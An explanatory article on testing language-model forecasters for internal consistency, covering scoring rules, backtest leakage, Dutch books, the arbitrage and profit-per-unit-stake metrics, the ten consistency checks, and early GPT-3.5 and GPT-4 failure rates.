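# Arbitrage and temporal consistency tests of language model forecasters

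## What does it mean for forecasts to be consistent?

Arbitrage tests and temporal consistency tests are ways to evaluate language models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. Both rely on the fact that related probabilities must be consistent with each other. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of a dry day, at least one answer is wrong because the two should add up to 100%. In an arbitrage test, researchers look for sets of answers on which a trader could make a sure profit. In a temporal test, they check whether someone could have predicted the direction in which a model's probabilities move.

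The forecaster in these studies is a language model, together with its prompt and any tools such as a search engine, that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat it as a function from yes-or-no questions to numbers between 0 and 1, regardless of how it works internally. Researchers usually ask each question in a fresh session, so the model has no record of its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, chose this format because it resembles ordinary use, where different people ask different questions in sessions that share no context. Separate sessions also make the test more informative, because a model that saw a question and its negation together could subtract one answer from 100%. When it sees them separately, any agreement has to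 come from the way it arrives at its numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

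### Scoring a forecast

To measure accuracy, one needs to know how each question turned out and have a rule that converts a probability and an outcome into a score. The most common rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so Paleka and colleagues use 0.25 as the mark of random guessing.

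The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. With natural logarithms, the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster that had said 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

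Both rules are *strictly proper*: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster's real probability is q and it reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the only part that depends on the report, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q.

However, this guarantee applies to the expected score, not the chance of coming first on a leaderboard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecaster in 2023 that thinks either side is equally likely to win the next US presidential election, but picks a winner anyway and bases all its forecasts about politics in 2025 on that pick. It has a 50% chance of failing completely and a 50% chance of doing extremely well, so it is much more likely to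 come first than a forecaster whose predictions reflect its uncertainty about the election.

### Why outcomes are often missing

Both scores need outcomes, which long-range questions don't have yet. *Pitfalls* says a proper live evaluation, in which researchers collect forecasts and wait for the events, takes months or years. Even on ForecastBench, a new system has to wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard. A score that arrives in 2028 is little help to someone deciding today whether to rely on a forecast about 2028.

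The usual shortcut is a backtest, in which researchers ask the model, as of some past date, about events that have since resolved, and score it immediately. Backtests risk leakage, where information from after the pretended date reaches the model. Some leakage is purely logical. The same paper compares it to a time traveller from 2035 asking you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. You can safely answer yes, because otherwise the traveller could not grade you yet. Similarly, a real question from 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test takes place in 2025 and uses only resolved questions can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. In one dataset that researchers had used for backtests, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and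 needed no forecasting, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

Search tools leak too. When the team searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, the search engine returned pages about US politics, although the date only acquired that association in January 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date, and the ranking of the rest depends on what the search engine's developers and algorithms have learned since. Nor can one rely entirely on a model's stated training cutoff, the date after which it should have no knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Biden and Xi on November 15, 2023, once the prompt told it that its cutoff was November. (The model may have guessed: newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

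Even partial leakage can greatly improve a forecaster's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leaked memory as something that pulls an honest forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the Brier score is 0.36. A memory that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full memorization would bring.

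The standard way to detect leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is close to useless. Four of the five leading models they examined failed it on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, and this affects their scores in the same way as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two, however many questions are added. Leakage can be estimated with an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before the questions resolved. Using this approach, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison. But the approach takes a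 lot of work, and it can't help evaluate forecasts on questions that haven't resolved yet, such as those about 2028.

### The Dutch book

Checking forecasts against each other does not require knowing any outcomes. The classical way to make this idea precise is to treat a probability as a price. A forecaster that gives an event a 60% probability is then assumed to be willing to buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

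Paleka and colleagues begin *Consistency Checks* with a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A trader sells the model a ticket on each party for 0.60, and each ticket pays 1 if its party wins. At most one party can win, so the trader keeps at least 0.20 of the 1.20 collected. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

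The trader doesn't need an opinion about the election, only the logical relation between the questions. If the model had given each party 40%, the trader could buy both tickets for 0.80 and collect 1 if either party won, but would lose the 0.80 if a third candidate won. These forecasts are consistent and offer no sure profit, because a third candidate could have the remaining 20%. If only two parties could win, the same forecasts would be open to a Dutch book, since buying both tickets would guarantee a profit of 0.20.

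In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a result about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. For any finite collection of events, there is no Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. Forecasts that satisfy this condition are called *consistent*, or "coherent" in many papers.

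One direction of the theorem is easy to see. If some probability distribution yields all the forecasts, then each ticket's price equals its expected value under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot make money in every possible outcome.

The other direction is easier to see in a drawing of the election. There are three outcomes: the first party wins, the second party wins, or neither does. If a forecast is a pair of numbers, one for each party's chance of winning, the outcomes are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each probability distribution over the outcomes gives a weighted average of these points, so the consistent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle, beyond the edge where the two numbers add up to 1. Whenever a point lies outside a shape like this, a straight line (or,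 with more events, a flat surface) can separate the point from the shape, and the direction at right angles to it gives the trader's stakes. In the example, that means selling equal amounts of both tickets, as the trader did.

The "if and only if" is the valuable part for anyone testing a model because, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, a set of forecasts that admits no Dutch book has passed every possible test of consistency on those forecasts. This holds only for the questions asked, so adding a related question may make a Dutch book possible, and consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

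A Dutch book shows a conflict within one set of opinions, but it is not obvious that a language model answering in separate sessions has one set of opinions. Andrews suggests giving the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, in every session of a batch, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree at all. Even then, the answers vary from run to run. An election model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is strictly inconsistent, but Paleka and colleagues remark that this is no reason to discard it. Researchers therefore measure the size of a violation by the profit that the trader can guarantee.

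### Consistency over time

All the forecasts so far belong to a single moment. There is a corresponding rule for how a forecast may change, and it follows from a basic fact about probability. Let A be the event in question and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. A has to happen either along with E or without it, so

P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E).

This is the law of total probability, one of the ten rules in *Consistency Checks*. One can test it at a single moment by asking a model for the probability of A, the probability of E, and the probabilities of A given E and given not E.

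Now suppose that the reasoner is about to learn whether E is true, and that it will then adopt the matching conditional probability as its new probability for A. The right-hand side of the equation turns into the average of the reasoner's possible future probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about. The left-hand side is the probability it holds now. So the expected future probability equals the present one, and this is the *martingale property*. (A martingale, in mathematics, is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.)

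A forecaster might give a company a 30% chance of going bankrupt and expect next week's accounts to move that forecast to either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. These forecasts are consistent, because the average of 50% and 10% is 30%. If good accounts would only lower the forecast to 20%, the average would be 35%. The forecast today should then also be 35%, because it should equal the average forecast expected next week.

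A trader who knew about those future prices could turn the gap into a Dutch book spread over two dates. Today the trader buys a bankruptcy ticket for 0.30, planning to sell it back next week for 0.50 if the accounts are bad or 0.20 if they are good, a gain of 0.20 or a loss of 0.10. To make the profit the same in both cases, the trader also sells three tenths of a ticket on the accounts being bad. At the forecaster's price of 0.50 per ticket, this brings in 0.15, and it costs 0.30 if the accounts are bad. The total is 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.05 with bad accounts and −0.10 + 0.15 = 0.05 with good ones. Either way, the trader's profit equals the gap in the forecast.

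Consistency requires the average change in a forecast to be zero, but a consistent forecast can still move in one direction most of the time. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that a strike will begin within two months, with a 10% chance for each month. There is a 90% chance that no strike begins in the first month, in which case the forecast falls to about 11%. If a strike does begin that month, the forecast rises to 100%. The average of the updated forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, is still 20%. Someone who saw only a few such forecasts might think they were drifting downwards for no good reason.

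The single-moment version of the test requires asking models for conditional probabilities, which they may handle poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from late 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A model may therefore break the rule because it misunderstood the condition. The alternative is to ask questions without conditions, track how a model's forecasts actually change, and look for a pattern, though what such a pattern can establish is a separate problem.

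### Reasoners with limited time

De Finetti's standard is impossible to meet in full because it requires certainty about every mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory forbids giving a statement a lower probability than something that implies it, so a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit can therefore make a Dutch book against anybody who has not. The martingale property has a similar problem. The derivation above assumes that a belief changes only when evidence arrives, but somebody who works out the digit is right to change their mind without any new evidence from the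 world.

Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement. Their reasoner posts daily prices for sentences in a formal language, while a slow process proves theorems one at a time. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader may use any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time (the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task), but may risk only a limited amount of money. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make profits that grow without limit. They show that an algorithm can meet this criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades, so the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and posts the prices at which the combined trader would make no trades.

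If a reasoner meets this requirement, its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. Over time, its current probability for a sentence also comes to match what it expects its later probability to be, which is a counterpart of the martingale property.

The criterion cannot serve directly as a test for a language model, because it concerns unlimited profit over an infinite sequence of days. A reasoner that satisfies it may still fall for a Dutch book on each of the next million days, provided that no trader's winnings grow without limit. No finite batch of forecasts could therefore show whether a model meets the criterion. The paper also acknowledges that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long one has to wait, and it calls the algorithm impractical.

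A test on a real model is much stricter but covers far fewer questions. The researcher fixes a short list of questions, writes down every combination of outcomes that logic allows, and computes the profit a trader could guarantee on that list. Any profit above zero is a violation, even if the model might have done better with more time. Most of the relations in these tests are elementary, such as an event and its negation or two parties that cannot both win, so a shortage of computing time does not plausibly excuse a model that gives each party a 60% chance of winning. The same standard would be unfair for questions about distant digits of π, which take much more computation to answer.

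## How is an inconsistency measured as guaranteed profit?

If a forecaster will trade any number of tickets at its stated prices, the profit from a Dutch book has no limit. A trader who can make a sure $0.20 can make a sure $2 million by placing the same bets ten million times. To measure an inconsistency by the profit it allows, we therefore have to limit the trader. Paleka and colleagues let the price move against the trader with every purchase or sale, and call the resulting profit the *arbitrage metric*. Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and cap the total size of the bets, which gives the *profit per unit stake*. Both measures are zero exactly when the forecasts are consistent, but they can rank two inconsistencies differently.

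### Prices that move

A market maker always quotes a price and trades with anyone who wants to. The arbitrage metric uses a *logarithmic market maker*, a device that goes back to work by Robin Hanson in 2002. It opens with the forecaster's probability as its price, raises the price a little for every fraction of a ticket the trader buys, and lowers it for every fraction the trader sells. A trader who moves the price from f to p ends up with a profit of

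log p − log f if the event happens, and

log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it does not,

in natural logarithms. (A loss is a negative profit.) Suppose the price starts at 0.50 and the trader buys until it reaches 0.60. This takes 0.405 tickets at an average price of 0.55, so it costs 0.223. If the event happens, the tickets pay 0.405 and the trader has made 0.182. If it doesn't, the trader has lost the 0.223.

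The trader's profit is the logarithmic score for a forecast of p minus the logarithmic score for a forecast of f, so the trader makes money only by forecasting better than the forecaster did. The profit on one question is also capped. If the price opens at 0.50, even a trader who knows the answer can make at most log 2, or about 0.69.

With several related questions, the trader chooses a new price for each and adds up the profits. The arbitrage metric is then

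V = max over p, min over ω, of Σᵢ [score(pᵢ, ωᵢ) − score(fᵢ, ωᵢ)],

where ω is one possible way for all the questions to turn out together. It is easiest to read from the inside. The sum is the trader's total profit if the questions turn out as in ω. The minimum picks the worst outcome for the trader, and the maximum means that the trader chooses the prices that make this worst outcome as good as possible.

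The logical relation between the questions enters the calculation only through the list of joint outcomes over which the minimum is taken. For a question and its negation, the list has two entries, (yes, no) and (no, yes). If it also contained (yes, yes) and (no, no), any two forecasts would be consistent and the trader could never guarantee a profit.

V is zero for consistent forecasts. If they all come from one probability distribution, no other prices can have a better expected logarithmic score under that distribution, because the score is proper. Therefore, no other prices can score better in every outcome. If the forecasts are inconsistent, there is a Dutch book against them, and the trader can guarantee a profit by placing a version of it so small that the prices barely move.

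### The ten checks

Paleka and colleagues apply this formula to ten kinds of question sets. In the table, A, B and C are events and P is the forecaster's probability.

| Check | Questions asked | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which is the same event in other words | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
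| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at least 0, and no more than P(A) or P(B) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) or 1 |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
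| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The last three checks need a third possible outcome for a question, besides yes and no. For example, "If the company launches its rocket this year, will it reach orbit?" has no answer if the company never launches. The question then resolves to "none", its market is void, and the trader neither gains nor loses on it. The Cond check on this example therefore has three joint outcomes: the rocket launches and reaches orbit, it launches and fails, or it never launches.

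### Working out the profit

For Negation, the formula reduces to a short expression. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader should leave the prices consistent, because any remaining inconsistency would allow a further sure profit. So the trader moves the price of the event to some p and the price of its negation to 1 − p. Adding the profits on the two questions gives

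log [p² / (a(1 − b))] if the event happens, and

log [(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)] if it does not.

A higher p increases the first and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens when p and 1 − p are in the same proportion as √(a(1 − b)) and √((1 − a)b). Since p and 1 − p add up to 1,

p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

and putting this back into either profit gives

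V = −2 log [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the bracket is 0.447 + 0.548 = 0.995, and V is about 0.010. The trader moves the prices to 0.449 and 0.551. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, as in the election example, the trader moves both prices to 0.5, and V is about 0.041. A possible third candidate doesn't change this, because a trader who has lowered both prices makes even more if neither party wins. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, V is about 0.057, and the corrected prices are 0.966 and 0.034.

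The first and last of these pairs both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the last allows more than five times the profit. Subtracting the forecast for the negation from 1 gives a second forecast for the event. The first pair therefore gives the event both a 50% and a 40% chance. The last pair gives it both an 89% and a 99% chance, so the chance that it doesn't happen is either 11% or 1%, the first of which is eleven times the second. If the two implied probabilities are both close to p and differ by a small amount d, the profit is roughly d² / (4p(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. The profit also grows with the square of the gap, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 allow a profit of only 0.0001, a hundredth of the profit from 0.5 and 0.6.

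Paleka and colleagues count the extra weight on extreme probabilities as an advantage over the mostly linear, ad hoc measures of 2023, which would score 0.5 and 0.6 the same as 0.89 and 0.01. It often is an advantage, since someone insuring a dam cares a lot whether the chance of failure is 1% or 11%. However, the extra weight comes from the logarithmic score, not from the rules of probability. Their general definition allows any proper scoring rule, and if the market maker paid by the Brier score, both pairs would allow the same profit of 0.005.

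Paraphrase is calculated like Negation, except that the second forecast is used directly instead of being subtracted from 1. If a model gives an event 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another, a trader who moves both forecasts to the same price, anywhere between 0.529 and 0.576, makes money whatever happens. The best price is 0.555, which guarantees a profit of 0.095. It is found by averaging the log-odds of the two forecasts, where the log-odds of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the same method works for any number of wordings. For example, forecasts of 90% and 50% are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the trader moves both to 3 to 1, or 75%.

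For Cond, suppose a forecaster gives the rocket a 50% chance of launching, a 50% chance of reaching orbit if it launches, and a 40% chance of doing both. The last number should have been 25%. The trader moves the three prices to 0.547, 0.586 and 0.320, with these (rounded) results:

| Outcome | Launch | Orbit if launched | Launch and orbit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches and reaches orbit | +0.090 | +0.158 | −0.222 | +0.026 |
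| Launches and fails | +0.090 | −0.188 | +0.125 | +0.026 |
| Never launches | −0.099 | void | +0.125 | +0.026 |

The total equals the guaranteed profit from a Paraphrase violation with forecasts of 0.25 and 0.40. In general, a Cond violation allows the same guaranteed profit as a Paraphrase violation whose two forecasts are the product P(A) × P(B given A) and the forecast for both events together.

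Most of the other checks have no manageable formula, so Paleka and colleagues compute the profit numerically. Their algorithm starts with the forecasts as prices and changes them all at once, at rates that make the trader's profit grow equally fast in every possible outcome. It stops when the prices are consistent.

### What the corrected prices guarantee

Because the trader's profit is a difference in logarithmic scores, the corrected prices must have a total score at least V higher than the original forecasts in every possible outcome. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the total score is −1.609 if the event happens and −1.204 if it doesn't. With the corrected prices of 0.449 and 0.551, the totals are −1.599 and −1.194, an improvement of 0.010 either way. Andrews describes the arbitrage metric as the improvement that someone trying to improve the forecasts could guarantee in the worst case.

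The guarantee covers the total, but a single forecast may get worse. If the event in this example happens, 0.449 was a worse forecast for it than 0.5, but the gain on the negation makes up for the loss.

The guarantee also does not extend to other scores. Suppose the forecasts are 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation, and the trader raises them to 0.966 and 0.034. If the event then doesn't happen, the sum of the two squared errors rises from 1.77 to 1.87, because the first forecast worsens by more than the second improves. The logarithmic score still improves, because its penalty for the original 0.01 is so large that raising it to 0.034 outweighs the damage to the other forecast. This affects the experiments in which Paleka and colleagues use corrected prices as forecasts, since they judge accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on squared error.

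### When does a check fail?

Forecasts are almost never exactly consistent, so a count of failures needs a threshold. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing a check if it allows a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for its negation allow about this much profit, as does giving two parties a total chance of 110% of winning the same election. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

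The same threshold is stricter for some forecasts than for others. Forecasts of 0.98 and 0.07 for an event and its negation add up to only 105%, but they fail because they allow a profit of 0.016. The threshold is more lenient for larger sets of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two events a 50% chance, both together 25%, and at least one of them 65%. By the AndOr rule, the last two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 90%. The forecasts are off by 0.1, as they were for 0.5 and 0.6, but the correction is now spread over four questions, so the profit is only about 0.0055 and the forecasts pass. Paleka and colleagues rightly point out that their scores can be added up across checks because they are all measured in the trader's profit, but this doesn't make the failure rates of two different checks comparable.

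Their second measure, the *frequentist metric*, is based on one way small inconsistencies might arise. A forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world could answer each question by running the simulator n times and reporting the fraction of runs in which the event happens. Because it uses a fresh batch of runs for each question, even this ideal forecaster would give slightly inconsistent answers. If the true probability is p, the variance of its answer is p(1 − p)/n.

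The metric is the observed gap divided by the standard deviation that such a forecaster's gap would have, leaving out the factor that depends on n. For Negation it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecasts are exactly 0 or 1. For rules that are inequalities, such as Consequence, the metric is zero if the forecasts obey the rule.

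The cut-off is 0.129, which is 0.05 multiplied by 2.58. The 0.05 is 1/√400, from assuming 400 simulations per question, and 99% of a normal distribution lies within 2.58 standard deviations of its mean. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 have a value of 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 have a value of 0.143 and fail. The cut-off therefore nearly agrees with the 0.01 threshold, as Paleka and colleagues intended. The assumed 400 simulations only set how strict the test is and don't estimate any model's noise, so a failure doesn't show that the gap is larger than the model's own variation from run to run.

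For small violations of Negation, the arbitrage metric is about half the square of the frequentist metric. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the frequentist metric is 0.143 and the arbitrage metric is about 0.010. Both metrics therefore rank small violations in the same order, but their averages weight them differently. Because the arbitrage metric roughly squares the gap, a few large contradictions can dominate its average. A forecaster that is slightly inconsistent everywhere looks relatively worse on the frequentist metric.

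### Fixed prices and a limited stake

Andrews and Sarkar return to the original Dutch book, in which prices stay put, and limit the number of tickets. Let sᵢ be the number of tickets that the trader buys on event i, with a negative number for sales, and let xᵢ(ω) be 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. The trader's profit in outcome ω is the sum of sᵢ(xᵢ(ω) − fᵢ). The measure is

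max over s, min over ω, of Σᵢ sᵢ(xᵢ(ω) − fᵢ), with Σᵢ |sᵢ| ≤ 1.

Finding the largest guaranteed profit is a *linear programme*, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The variables are the stakes and a number t, the constraints require the profit to be at least t in every outcome, and the quantity to maximize is t. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

One example uses forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its returns over the previous 60 days. In separate sessions, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide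 one. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the purchased tickets pays exactly what the trader owes on the ticket sold, and otherwise no ticket pays anything. So the profit is always the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.0111.

The model had answered other questions about the same stock, and the programme could also have bet on those. It placed the whole stake on these three because they gave the largest profit per ticket.

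Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to make the forecasts consistent while keeping the largest single change as small as possible. In the example, raising the first two forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them consistent. Any consistent set of forecasts must change at least one of the three by at least this much.

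To prove the upper bound, suppose there are consistent forecasts that differ from the model's by at most ε on every question. Under the distribution behind them, each ticket is mispriced by at most ε, so a trader with a total stake of one has an expected profit of at most ε. The guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected profit, so it is also at most ε. Andrews and Sarkar show that the trader can reach this limit by using the minimax theorem, which lets them swap the order of the maximum and the minimum.

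We can also use the dual to find how much of a violation could come from rounding. The models in the study gave probabilities to four decimal places, which changes each forecast by at most 0.00005. Rounding alone therefore can't create a profit above 0.00005.

By the same minimax argument, the arbitrage metric is also the smallest expected loss in total score that the forecaster could suffer, compared with reporting the true probabilities, if the true distribution were a consistent one. Both measures are therefore distances to the nearest consistent forecasts, one based on the largest change in any probability and the other on the loss in logarithmic score.

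For the two parties at 60% each, the trader sells half a ticket on each. This brings in 0.60 and costs at most 0.50, so the profit per unit stake is 0.10. By the dual, that is also the distance from 0.6 down to 0.5. For a question and its negation, the measure is always half the amount by which the total misses 1:

| Forecasts for a question and its negation | Total | Arbitrage metric | Profit per unit stake |
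|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.05 |

The measures rank the last two rows in opposite orders. The cap limits the number of tickets, not the money spent, so a ticket priced at 0.01 uses as much of the trader's stake as one priced at 0.60. An error of a few percentage points therefore counts the same at any probability. Someone who worries about rare disasters will probably prefer the logarithmic measure, but profit per unit stake is easier to interpret, because a value of 0.05 means at least one probability must change by five percentage points.

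When a forecaster contradicts itself on several unrelated topics, the arbitrage metric adds up the profits, so ten equal contradictions score ten times as much as one. If the trader's total stake is fixed instead, spreading bets over equally good opportunities gains nothing, so ten contradictions score the same as one.

### Selected checks and complete tests

Andrews and Sarkar see the relations tested as the main difference between their method and that of Paleka and colleagues. The ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues are templates for small sets of questions, and each set gets its own score. Andrews and Sarkar's linear programme covers all the questions asked and uses every logical relation among them at once.

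Templates can miss contradictions. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 40% chance. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, since two candidates can have a total chance of 80%. None of the ten checks would fail on these forecasts. But a trader can sell a third of a ticket on each candidate, collect 0.40 in total and pay out 0.333, for a sure profit of 0.067.

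Even within one set of questions, a rule can miss an inconsistency that checking every possible outcome would reveal. Suppose a forecaster gives A and B a 50% chance each, with a 90% chance that both happen and a 10% chance that at least one happens. These forecasts satisfy the AndOr equation, since both sides add up to 100%, but they are still inconsistent. The trader could buy the ticket on "A or B" for 0.10 and sell the ticket on "A and B" for 0.90. The max-min formula, applied to the four possible outcomes, would give a positive profit.

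Andrews extends the case for complete tests from de Finetti's theorem to other *representation theorems*, which state that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some objective, such as a probability distribution or a utility function, could account for it. Many studies of language models test only a few of the conditions, so a model that passes may still violate others that a complete test would cover.

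De Finetti's theorem is the simplest of the three cases Andrews considers. The second is Afriat's theorem, which plays the same role for choices of what to buy on a given budget. The third, by Echenique and Saito, covers investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. A model with consistent probabilities and sensible preferences could still fail the third test, because its investments might not reflect the probabilities it states. Andrews proposes using the size of the violations both to evaluate models and as a penalty in training.

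Complete tests are hard to scale because the programme needs a list of every possible combination of outcomes, and twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions already have more than a million. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by dividing each day's stock return into four ranges, which gives 4 outcomes for one day and 256 for four days. They also know the logical relations between their questions by construction. For questions about politics or technology, somebody has to work out those relations. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the combined questions and used a second model call to reject those that didn't fit the intended relation. If a faulty question isn't caught, a consistent forecaster may appear inconsistent.

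Scores also depend on which questions a researcher asks. Adding a question can never reduce the profit per unit stake, because the trader can ignore the new ticket. In the example with three candidates at 40% each, a researcher who asked about only two of them would report a score of 0, while one who asked about all three would report 0.067 for the same forecaster. Comparing the consistency of two models therefore requires asking both the same questions.

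Keeping the number of questions the same is not enough either. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. Each set had four questions about which range the first stock's return would fall in, and four about joint results for both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the joint questions covered every way in which the first stock could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint questions were spread over different ranges, so no such equation applied. The profit per unit stake was on average 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, which impose one more equation. In a similar comparison of questions about one stock on two days, the difference was 0.0021.

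## How often do language models contradict themselves across related questions?

Four studies between 2023 and 2026 asked language models related questions separately, and all four found contradictions. Each used its own questions, measure and threshold, so their failure rates can't show whether models have become more consistent. The rates are more useful for showing which questions cause contradictions and how much the results depend on the way the researcher asks.

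### The first tests

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for a way to find mistakes in systems whose work humans can no longer grade. In one of their test cases, they gave 380 sets of forecasting questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

A typical negation pair asked whether women would hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether they would hold half or fewer. For the paraphrase check, GPT-4 reworded each question three times and the researchers threw out bad rewordings by hand. The monotonicity check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The last check used Bayes' rule,

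P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

which holds because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen.

The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The researchers asked each question three times, took the median answer, and scored each violation from 0 to 1. They called a violation "strong" if it was above 0.2:

| Check | Sets of questions | A violation is strong if | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
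|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | the two forecasts miss a total of 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | the highest and lowest of four forecasts differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | the rank correlation between forecasts and years is below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | the two products differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

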